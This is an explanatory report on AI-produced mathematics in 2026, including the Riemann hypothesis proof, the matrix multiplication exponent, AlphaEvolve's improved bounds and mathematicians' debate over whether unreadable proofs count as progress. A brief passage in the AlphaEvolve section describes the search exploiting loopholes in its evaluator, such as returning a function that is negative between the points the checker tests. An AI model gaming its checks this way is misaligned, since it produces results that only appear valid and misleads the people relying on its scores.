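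The idea for the arithmetic part goes back to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of an analogue of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions, he built a polynomial that vanishes M times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/M solutions, and a larger M gives a better limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude found one in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. Each lift in a chain partly substitutes for a repeated zero. For primes up to X, the proof uses a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

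By Alpöge's account, he recognised Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in one of the lesser results of OpenAI's October release. He then guided Claude to a setting where chaining theta lifts looked promising. Claude suggested the length of the chain and much of what followed, in a branch of the theory that Alpöge had not mastered. The work was a collaboration between Claude and an expert who had prepared for the problem since he was a student. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

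It is harder to tell whether the proof contains new mathematics. Williams recalls Tao saying in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. On a first look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory and symmetry. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell, and compares the approach to a chess computer's deep search. The proof may still make the kind of new connection Tao described. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both old, but joining them in this way appears to be new.

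The size of the first version is a poor measure of the difficulty. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke and that the real number was 60,000. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and six separate proof checkers accepted the short one.

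People can already follow the analytic part. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of it but leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Rubinstein's own guide is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves what is missing, but nobody has yet explained that part in terms a number theorist would find satisfying.

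Number theorists disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. On his blog Persiflage, Calegari disagreed, since the alternative was to throw the proof away, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book off a shelf, then accepted a reader's objection that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement. Calegari and Conrad were also reacting to a rival 940-page draft proof, which Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, had written without AI and a colleague had posted the same day. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in Masullo's draft, and Calegari doubted that it would succeed.

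### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

The most recent case is the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in six papers dated 4 December 2026. Perelman proved the original conjecture, which concerns three dimensions.

Two spaces can match continuously but not smoothly, when every way of lining them up creates a crease somewhere. In 1956 John Milnor surprised topologists by finding seven-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere in this way, now called exotic spheres. Four dimensions is the hardest case. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any space with certain basic features of the four-dimensional sphere matches it continuously, but his methods could not show whether the match is smooth. Several people proposed candidates for an exotic four-dimensional sphere, but Selman Akbulut, Robert Gompf and others showed that many of these smoothly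 match the ordinary one.

The papers construct exotic four-dimensional spheres, and the main result has a Lean proof. Topologists have not had time to assess the work carefully, but the importance of the question was never in doubt. Spacetime has four dimensions, and four was the only low dimension in which nobody knew whether exotic spheres exist.

### Neglected, overlooked or hard

Specialists had worked on each of these seven problems for decades, whereas most Erdős problems had been neglected. But most people who studied unit distances had tried to prove Erdős right, and those who worked on the Jacobian conjecture had also mostly hoped to prove it, often in two dimensions, while the counterexample is in three. The long-tail explanation therefore partly applies to these two problems, since AI succeeded partly by looking where fewer people had looked. It doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis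 and local smoothing, which experts believed and had tried to prove in every way they could think of.

The Jacobian conjecture and the cycle double cover conjecture are the clearest examples of problems with a simple solution that people had missed. The first has an answer that one can write down and check by routine calculation, and the second seems to have a fairly short proof. The unit distance result is a less clear example. Its argument fits in 18 pages, but only a number theorist would have had the tools, and number theorists had little reason to think about points in a plane.

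The proof of the Riemann hypothesis remained long even after Sernau shortened it. It was also the result for which an expert's guidance mattered most. This fits the trade-off between autonomy and difficulty that Tao had described in January, although the problems at both ends of that trade-off had since become far harder. The October result on zeros above 7/8 and the local smoothing proof fit it less well, since both came from OpenAI's own models and neither had a collaborator as central as Alpöge.

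### What a few striking cases can prove

One correct solution is enough to show that an ability exists. Between March and the end of May 2026, AI showed that it could answer a question experts had long cared about, however many failures OpenAI had left out of its announcement. Later, the local smoothing case showed that AI wasn't limited to counterexamples or combinatorics, and the Riemann hypothesis case showed that it wasn't limited to obscure topics.

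A model produced the unit distance result without mathematical hints, but the Riemann proof also depended on a very good number theorist who spent weeks on the problem. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the proof as something Claude does when asked. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis and produced a smaller new result about the zeta function instead.

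This section includes only problems that AI solved, so its seven cases can't be used to estimate how often AI succeeds on such problems. A system that solves one in a hundred of the central problems it tries could, with enough attempts, produce the same list as a system that solves half of them.

The Riemann hypothesis is partly an exception. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's reason, which is that people had named this problem as a test long before it was solved, whereas with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easier for it. A proof had not been expected soon, either. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong records put the chance that any further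 Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%. The problem was therefore not chosen after the answer was known. The result still doesn't give a success rate, because it is a single case and the number of failed attempts before it is unknown.

P versus NP, the other problem that people most often named in advance, was still open in early December 2026. It is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

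## Improved bounds and explicit constructions

Most of the famous problems that AI settled in 2026 had a yes-or-no answer, but many other AI results only narrow the range in which an unknown quantity can lie. One example is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In early 2025 mathematicians knew that it was at least 592 and at most 868. That May AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found an arrangement of 593, which reduced the number of possible values from 277 to 276. A computer can confirm the record by comparing all 175,528 pairs of balls.

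Each of these results comes with a number that beats the previous one, which makes them easy to count, and one problem can yield a new record every few months. But the number doesn't show whether the improvement took a new idea or whether any other mathematics depends on it, so the result's significance is hard to judge.

These problems also suit automation because a program can score every attempt and keep the slightly better ones, whereas it is often impossible to tell how close a failed proof came. But a better object improves only one of the two bounds. The other is a claim about all possible objects and needs a proof, so a search alone usually can't make the bounds meet.

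### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve combines a language model with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far and keeps the improvements. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a study that Tao co-wrote, describe the procedure:

1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that gives any candidate a numerical score.
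2. The person supplies a simple starting program and usually some advice.
3. A language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes variations on them.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The higher-scoring programs become the material for the next round.

In the usual "search mode", each program searches for the mathematical object instead of writing it down directly. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with checking a candidate, but in this mode one call can start a search through millions of candidates.

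In the harder "generalizer mode", a program has to produce a good object for every size n. The evaluator tests the program on many sizes, and researchers hope to see a pattern they can then prove.

The evaluator has to be very strict, because AlphaEvolve exploits loopholes in it. For example, if the evaluator checks whether a function is positive by testing only certain points, the search may return a function that is negative between them.

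### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them (34%), matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Some of the 67 already had proven answers, which AlphaEvolve could at best match. The team reported its failures, but it had mostly chosen problems that suited the tool, so 34% is not a success rate for open problems in general.

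The improvements took little time or money. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. A constant related to the size of Sidon sets was known to lie between 1.28 and 1.50992, and a small language model lowered the upper bound for a few dollars. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team, often without that expertise, needed a day or two.

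AlphaEvolve had mixed results on Erdős's questions. In his minimum overlap problem, one splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between their members occurs as few times as possible. For large n, some difference must occur at least 0.379005n times. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 0.380927n to 0.380924n, which closed less than 0.2% of the gap between the bounds. It found no counterexample to the Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture that every network in which every point has at least three links contains a loop whose length is a power of two.

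It also set records for some small cases of the Heilbronn problem, including the case of 11 points. The problem is to spread points out so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Erdős problem 507 is to find how quickly the area of that triangle shrinks as the number of points grows, and a better arrangement of 11 points does not help to solve it.

AlphaEvolve's work on a finite version of the Kakeya problem was more elegant but changed the bound just as little. Here the coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around to 0 at a prime p, and the goal is to find a small set that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, the best known sets had p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, plus an error of at most a constant times p. For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. The two largest terms, which matter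 most when p is large, stayed the same. For p = 101, the formula gives 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points in the space. Another AI system proved the formula, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

Expert advice could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. On a related problem in a plane with q² points, it at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. After the team told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it found such sets. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

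Even a failed search can be useful. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians can now quickly search for counterexamples to a possible inequality before trying to prove it.

### Four tests of an improved bound

Four questions help to separate the records that matter from the many that don't.

- Does the record change a constant or an exponent? If a method takes 5n² steps, reducing the 5 to 4 saves 20% at every size. Reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9 saves half the steps when n is 1,000 and three-quarters when n is a million.
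- What share of the remaining gap does it close? This requires a bound on the other side, and the share can look very different once that bound improves.
- Does it pass a barrier, a value that mathematicians have proved earlier methods can't beat? No amount of tuning gets those methods past such a value, so a result beyond it must contain something new.
- Do other people reuse the method? Nobody can answer this on the day of an announcement, but it is the best evidence that a record is more than an isolated number.

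The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same result. OpenAI's unit distance construction raised the exponent in the lower bound above 1 without giving a value, and OpenAI reports that Sawin's refinement reaches 1.014. The exponent in the upper bound is 4/3, so the refinement closes only about 4% of the gap between 1 and 4/3. The construction still matters because it refuted Erdős's conjecture.

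### The matrix multiplication exponent

The method students learn for multiplying two matrices (here, tables of numbers with two rows and two columns) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He had reportedly set out to prove that eight were necessary (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A larger matrix can be divided into four blocks that combine by the same rules, and each block can be divided again. Each doubling of the size n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the number of operations grows like n^2.807 instead of n³. The extra additions in Strassen's method don't affect the exponent.

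The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. The matrix multiplication exponent is the smallest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. The table takes its history of records from *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). The savings ignore constant factors, which are very large for these methods.

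| Period | Upper bound on the exponent | Reduction | Saving when n is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2024 | 2.375477 to 2.371339 | 0.004138 | 5.6% |
| August 2026 | 2.371339 to 2.371177 | 0.000162 | 0.2% |
| October 2026 | 2.371177 to 2.25 | 0.121177 | 81% |

OpenAI's October result lowered the upper bound on the exponent 29 times as much as all the work from 1990 to 2024. That earlier work had narrowed the gap between the bound and 2 by about 1%, and the new result narrowed it by a third.

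Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) set the August record in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. For decades every record had used some version of Strassen's "laser method", which by then required solving a huge optimisation problem. Any valid choice of the problem's parameters gives an upper bound on the exponent, and better choices give smaller upper bounds. Dupont and colleagues reformulated the problem so that they could handle about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. Their own optimisation program produced 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that program produced the rest.

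The same approach produced two more records. The second, Zadeh's, dated 6 October, lowered the bound of Dupont and colleagues by about 0.000018. Together, the three records lowered the exponent by 0.00018. In a tally of improved bounds, they would count as three entries, and OpenAI's 9/4 bound as one.

### How the new method passed the barrier

The laser method was known to be close to its limit. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014) proved that a broad version of the method, which covered the records of the time, could not reach an exponent below 2.3078 with the building blocks in use since 1990. *Further limitations of the known approaches for matrix multiplication* (2017) extended such limits to a much wider class of methods, though with a weaker bound. OpenAI's 2.25 is well below 2.3078, so a better choice of parameters can't explain it.

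Li (2026) identified the new idea in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. The older methods start from a computation that needs few operations and contains many small matrix products mixed together. The aim is to join these into a single large product, but they don't fit together because they share variables, and the same index may number the rows in one product and the columns in another. The laser method discards products until the rest no longer overlap, which loses much of the potential speedup.

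The new method avoids this loss by temporarily adding another computation, the multiplication of polynomials. Two polynomials with 100 coefficients each can be multiplied using 199 multiplications, instead of the 10,000 needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. This is done by evaluating both polynomials at 199 points, multiplying the two values at each point, and finding the polynomial that passes through the results. Adding this computation separates the overlapping products so that they can be joined in the right way. The extra work can be spread over so many repetitions that it doesn't affect the exponent.

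Li applies this idea to the building block that Strassen used in 1986, which lowers Strassen's bound from 2.479 to 2.322. This is below every bound that people and AI achieved with the laser method in the next 40 years. OpenAI's model then used polynomial multiplication as the starting computation as well, which lowered the exponent to 2.25.

### From a bound to an answer

On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument cannot give an exponent below 9/4. Some other idea might still get past this barrier, as OpenAI's got past the earlier one at 2.3078.

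Settling the exponent required a lower bound that holds for every possible algorithm. The best earlier lower bounds on the number of multiplications were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which are compatible with an exponent of 2. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2.

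Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. If some algorithm had a smaller exponent, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a network of small components that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Companion papers prove that such a network can't become smaller than a certain size, so the algorithm can't exist. The theorem about the exponent has a Lean proof, though the Lean version does not cover the constant ½ or algorithms that use division.

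Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Measured against the new lower bound of 9/4, the improvements from 1990 to 2024 had closed 3.3% of the gap, and the October method closed the rest. This improved bound became a full answer because somebody proved the matching lower bound, which no search for better constructions could have done.

### Reuse, and a lack of practical use

Other researchers took up the method within weeks. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and to matrices that aren't square. For example, the number of operations needed to multiply an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix grows barely faster than n⁴, the number of entries in the answer. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) replaced part of OpenAI's proof with a tool adapted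 from the older laser-method literature. In 2013, Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans had related two exponents without proving them equal, and Li used the method's central idea to prove that they are.

OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist but didn't construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic. Shpilka (2026) also gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) uses the new bounds to analyse an algorithm for a well-known logic problem. Because it reuses the bounds and not the method behind them, it provides less evidence about that method than Li's theorem does.

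Follow-up papers are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI makes them easier to write. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026), which cites OpenAI's preprint, discloses that AI helped with the design of the algorithm, the proof and the text. What follow-ups prove is therefore more informative than how many there are.

None of this speeds up ordinary computing. An exponent describes what happens as n grows without limit, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

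AI's results for matrices of fixed size are almost the reverse. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for matrices with complex entries. The saving is 2%, and repeating the new method on blocks gives an exponent of about 2.79, which was already out of date in 1979. But the matrices that computers multiply have fixed sizes. Also in 2025, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. The operation became 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This improvement would fail all four tests, because they measure importance to mathematics.

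### A conjecture refuted without a number

Erdős problem 1, for which he offered $500, shows that a conjecture can stay open through a long run of records. The problem, which GPT-6 Astra settled, is how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. For example, the set 3, 5, 6, 7 has N = 7, or about 0.44 × 2⁴.

Every record of this kind carries over to larger sets. Doubling every member and then adding 1 as a new member preserves the required property, because sums that include the 1 are odd and the others are even. The set has one more member and N has doubled, so N is the same fraction of 2ⁿ as before.

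A system such as AlphaEvolve might have lowered the record fraction from about 0.22 to 0.21 and later to 0.20, and both would have counted as improved bounds in a tally. Neither would have cast doubt on Erdős's conjecture, which Astra refuted by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

That theorem doesn't give the number of members a set needs before the fraction reaches, say, 0.1, or a new figure to compare with 0.22. It does settle the question that the figures could not.

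Astra's result also does not show how close N can come to the lower limit given by the following argument. Suppose we toss a coin for each number in the set to decide whether to include it in a sum. The variance of the sum, a measure of how widely it is spread, is at most nN²/4. But the 2ⁿ possible sums are all different whole numbers, so their variance must be at least (4ⁿ − 1)/12. Therefore N is at least about 2ⁿ/√(3n), which is 0.058 × 2ⁿ for a set of 100 numbers.

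### METR's optimisation records

In August 2026 METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined seven long-running series of records in optimisation. None showed a clear acceleration.

| Series | What METR found |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT, time to train a small language model | Five contributions credited to AI, a fairly small share of total progress |
| CIFAR-10, time to train an image classifier | AI set the latest acknowledged record, cutting 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
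| Hutter Prize, compressing a sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi, commercial optimisation software | About 1.4 times as fast after four annual releases |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Most improvements in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year, none credited to AI |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | A fall of only 0.0024 in the six improvements after 2010, all proved by people |

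At least one of the seven has since progressed. Three days after METR's note, Dupont and colleagues published the first record for the exponent that involved AI. The improvement was smaller than the previous one, which on its own would have supported METR's verdict. OpenAI's method then lowered the exponent by about 50 times as much as the six improvements that METR had counted, and the November proof ended the series. The slow progress up to August had shown how little more the laser method could achieve, but it was poor evidence about what a different method could do.

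The jump can't be generalised to the other six series, which measure how well working software performs. METR found the steadiness of those six puzzling. In January a research team had reported new records on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. Possible explanations include differences in how much people spend on each problem, how well it suits AI, and how much companies disclose.

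METR also collected data on mathematical bounds, including those for sphere packing, exponents in number theory and constants in combinatorics. It drew no conclusion about the pace of improvement because it did not think it understood the data well enough.

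## Do solved problems measure progress in mathematics?

Many mathematicians accept that AI has solved famous problems but deny that this measures how far mathematics has advanced. Their view predates the AI results. The geometer William Thurston, who died in 2012, wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves" (quoted in Bessis, 2026, *The fall of the theorem economy*). If Thurston was right, a proof that nobody can follow adds little, even if it solves a famous problem.

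### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists argued in an open letter that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach. Tao, who had made the same argument in his July lecture, signed the letter and posted it on his blog. The other signatories included Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska.

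The signatories called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They complained that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. Without this context, other mathematicians learn that a statement is true, but not which of their own problems the same method might solve.

Henry Cohn of MIT developed the argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) by comparing two pieces of human work. Shinichi Mochizuki says he has proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers with a + b = c. Cohn assumed for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but the wider mathematical community has not fully understood it, and it has had little influence. Cohn considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Viazovska solved a problem that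 Cohn had attempted for years, and her solution opened up many lines of work that he could join.

The Mochizuki example is imperfect. Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in the proof in 2018, so mathematicians may have ignored it because they doubted it rather than because it was hard to read. A Lean proof largely removes that doubt, so people can safely use the theorem even if they can't follow the argument. In November, hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional in this way.

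Cohn acknowledged that AI proofs may contain new and important ideas, but he complained that extracting them can be slow and very unpleasant, and that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. Bloom, an expert on the Erdős problems, expected mathematicians to need some time just to work out how Astra's solution to problem 571 relates to earlier work.

An announcement can even discourage people from doing this work. Bessis never wrote up the theorem he considers his best. After leaving academia, he added it as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would work out the details. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposed that universities and journals give new "motivated explanations" the kind of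 credit they have given to new proofs.

### How progress could stall amid many proofs

In his August talk, Litt described how the number of solved problems could keep rising while mathematics stalls. Universities reward people for papers and solved conjectures, and AI makes both easier to produce. In his scenario, the best career strategy is to let an AI system choose conjectures, solve them and check the answers, which can produce several short papers a day. Nobody reads most of these papers, not even the people who put their names on them, so nobody becomes more expert. Mathematicians also stop discussing unfinished work, because someone else could use AI to finish it first.

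Litt's early evidence for this was suggestive but thin. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture almost simultaneously, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the result. An OpenAI model reproduced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after Alpöge posted it, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. But mathematicians made simultaneous discoveries long before AI, so a few cases don't establish a trend. The numbers of questions and answers on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's research questions, have both fallen since the beginning of 2025. Litt thought AI was probably a large part of the reason, although activity had already been moving to other sites. The evidence of secrecy is somewhat stronger. Several colleagues told Litt they no longer discussed work in progress, and graduate students have independently reported the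 same fear.

Litt gave a more basic argument in September. A computer could derive theorems from the axioms forever, regardless of their meaning. It could also conjecture every possible statement in alphabetical order, so each new theorem would settle an "open problem". The number of solved problems would grow without limit, but almost none of the statements would be worth knowing. Part of a mathematician's job is therefore to find the right statements to prove.

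This rules out the raw count as a measure of progress, but not a count of famous problems, since blind derivation would almost never reach the Riemann hypothesis. Litt therefore imagined a machine that answers the most pressing questions, explains the answers beautifully and asks deeper ones. He thought mathematics would still need people, because the machine's output would not in itself be human understanding. That is a claim about the purpose of mathematics, so evidence about AI's abilities can't refute it. Litt also advised mathematicians against retreating to skills in which AI still lagged, such as building theories, because AI improves faster than universities adapt.

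### Replies to the letter

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he described a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a means. He had made this distinction in an essay a quarter of a century earlier, and he did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. For mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, a solution is already part of the goal.

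An experience from his own childhood supports the letter on one point. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that repeated differences of nth powers always become constant, with the value n!. He got nowhere with Fermat, but he later understood polynomials much better than he otherwise would have, a benefit that a person who simply receives a proof misses.

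The letter had over 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in one of the responses that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, took several decades and thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, yet mathematicians count it among their great achievements. This is a good reply to anyone who requires one person to understand a whole proof. It is weaker against Cohn, because specialists wrote each part of the classification and could explain it to others.

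The computational biologist Lior Pachter questioned whether mathematicians had ever put understanding first. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026), he argued that a community with that goal would have taken better care of its students and ideas. If he is right, mathematicians have fallen short of their ideal, but that doesn't make solving problems a better ideal.

Another objection is that sceptics change the test whenever AI passes it. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that an AI solution to a Millennium problem was a reason to panic. The charge is fair against people who named such a test and then dropped it, but not against Thurston or Gowers, who distinguished understanding from solving long before AI could do either. It also partly applies to the profession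 as a whole, which has given its highest honours for solved problems. Alex Kontorovich applied the same standard to AI when he said, in a New York Times article that The Straits Times reprinted, that one of the October proofs would earn a human an instant Fields medal.

### Usable ideas in unreadable proofs

In "The Mathocalypse", his post on the October release, Aaronson argued that new proofs matter because of what people can do with the ideas in them. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 results could put them to many new uses, some of them practical. But he wrote that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet, and he gave their potential uses as a reason to keep human understanding central. He therefore agrees with the signatories about the value of understanding. He disagreed with people who wanted companies to leave open problems alone, a position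 he called untenable.

His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. She read OpenAI's proof of it on the night of the release and found it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. The proof relied on a strange, recursive error-correcting code, unlike the ones specialists had been using. Moshkovitz thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Her first impressions suggest that a nearly unreadable proof can still be full of new ideas, and that AI can help mathematicians read proofs as well as produce them.

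Other experts also found ideas in AI's work, not just calculation. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, wrote in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) that the systems he had used were already producing "beautiful new ideas". More specifically, two very different October solutions used a technique of Roman Sauer's. Sauer had used it in one paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work. Applying the technique to such distant problems made the kind of connection that the signatories feared AI solutions would lack, although an expert who knew the technique had to point it out.

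### A hundred reactions and 268 survey answers

Sauer's comment comes from a collection of more than 100 short reactions that Proofs and Prompts began publishing on 8 October, two days after the release. The hosts wanted a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". Anyone could contribute by email, and each reaction appeared with the contributor's name but no affiliation or career stage.

Such a collection can't show what share of mathematicians consider the results significant, because the contributors chose to take part and wrote under their own names, and hardly any of them had had time to study a proof. The collection is more useful as expert testimony. For example, Sauer's recognition of his own method would be just as informative if nobody else had replied.

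Younger mathematicians answered a more structured set of questions in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). The three MIT researchers put a form online from 17 September to 8 October, and it spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth. They received 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the figures for several questions:

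| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The respondents were not a random sample, so the 70% could be off by more than the margin of about six percentage points that a random sample of this size would have. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, and people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say that the survey is not a rigorous data collection effort. Almost all the answers came in before the October release, so they can't be a response to it.

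Even a perfect survey of this kind would be weak evidence of how significant the solved problems are. A student who leaves because AI is solving the field's most important questions would give the same answer as one who leaves because AI is flooding it with papers nobody wants to read. The survey is more relevant to what happens next. Graduate students and postdocs would do much of the work of understanding AI proofs, so if many of them leave, more proofs will remain unexplained.

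The written comments are more informative than the percentages. One respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because of a closely related paper that AI had written. The respondent couldn't make sense of the paper's main theorem, and none of its human authors could clarify much. Another found it harder to justify building a theory step by step once AI had solved the problem meant to test the theory. But a third had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to understand the solutions. A fourth wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

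Later polls have different weaknesses. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol launched *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) on 24 October to see how opinions depend on people's jobs and circumstances, but its answers are public and he did not intend it to be rigorous. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) described an anonymous poll open only to people who have published a journal article in the past five years, which excludes many of the students whom Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed.

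### Early evidence of later use

How other people use a proof is better evidence of its significance than their opinions of it in the first week. If AI proofs add to human understanding, mathematicians should be able to simplify them, use their ideas to prove other theorems, and ask new questions because of them. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, but there are already some cases.

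Mathematicians soon generalised both the unit distance proof and the faster method for matrix multiplication, and used related ideas to settle other questions.

The most important reuse so far may be in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge says started from one of the lesser results of the October release. That result may only have reminded him of Stepanov's old method. Still, an AI proof that attracted little attention led within six weeks to a solution of the most famous problem in mathematics. This supports Aaronson's view that new proofs contain usable ideas. It also supports critics who object to using fame as a measure, because few people would have singled out that result as important.

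Simplification is harder to interpret as progress, because a shorter proof is easier to check but may be no easier to understand. Sernau's Lean version of the Riemann proof is an example.

Another October result has already led to a new question. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its data if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it can, though most experts had expected the opposite. Aaronson pointed out that if such a source could be built efficiently, the result could have consequences for decoding the radiation from a black hole.

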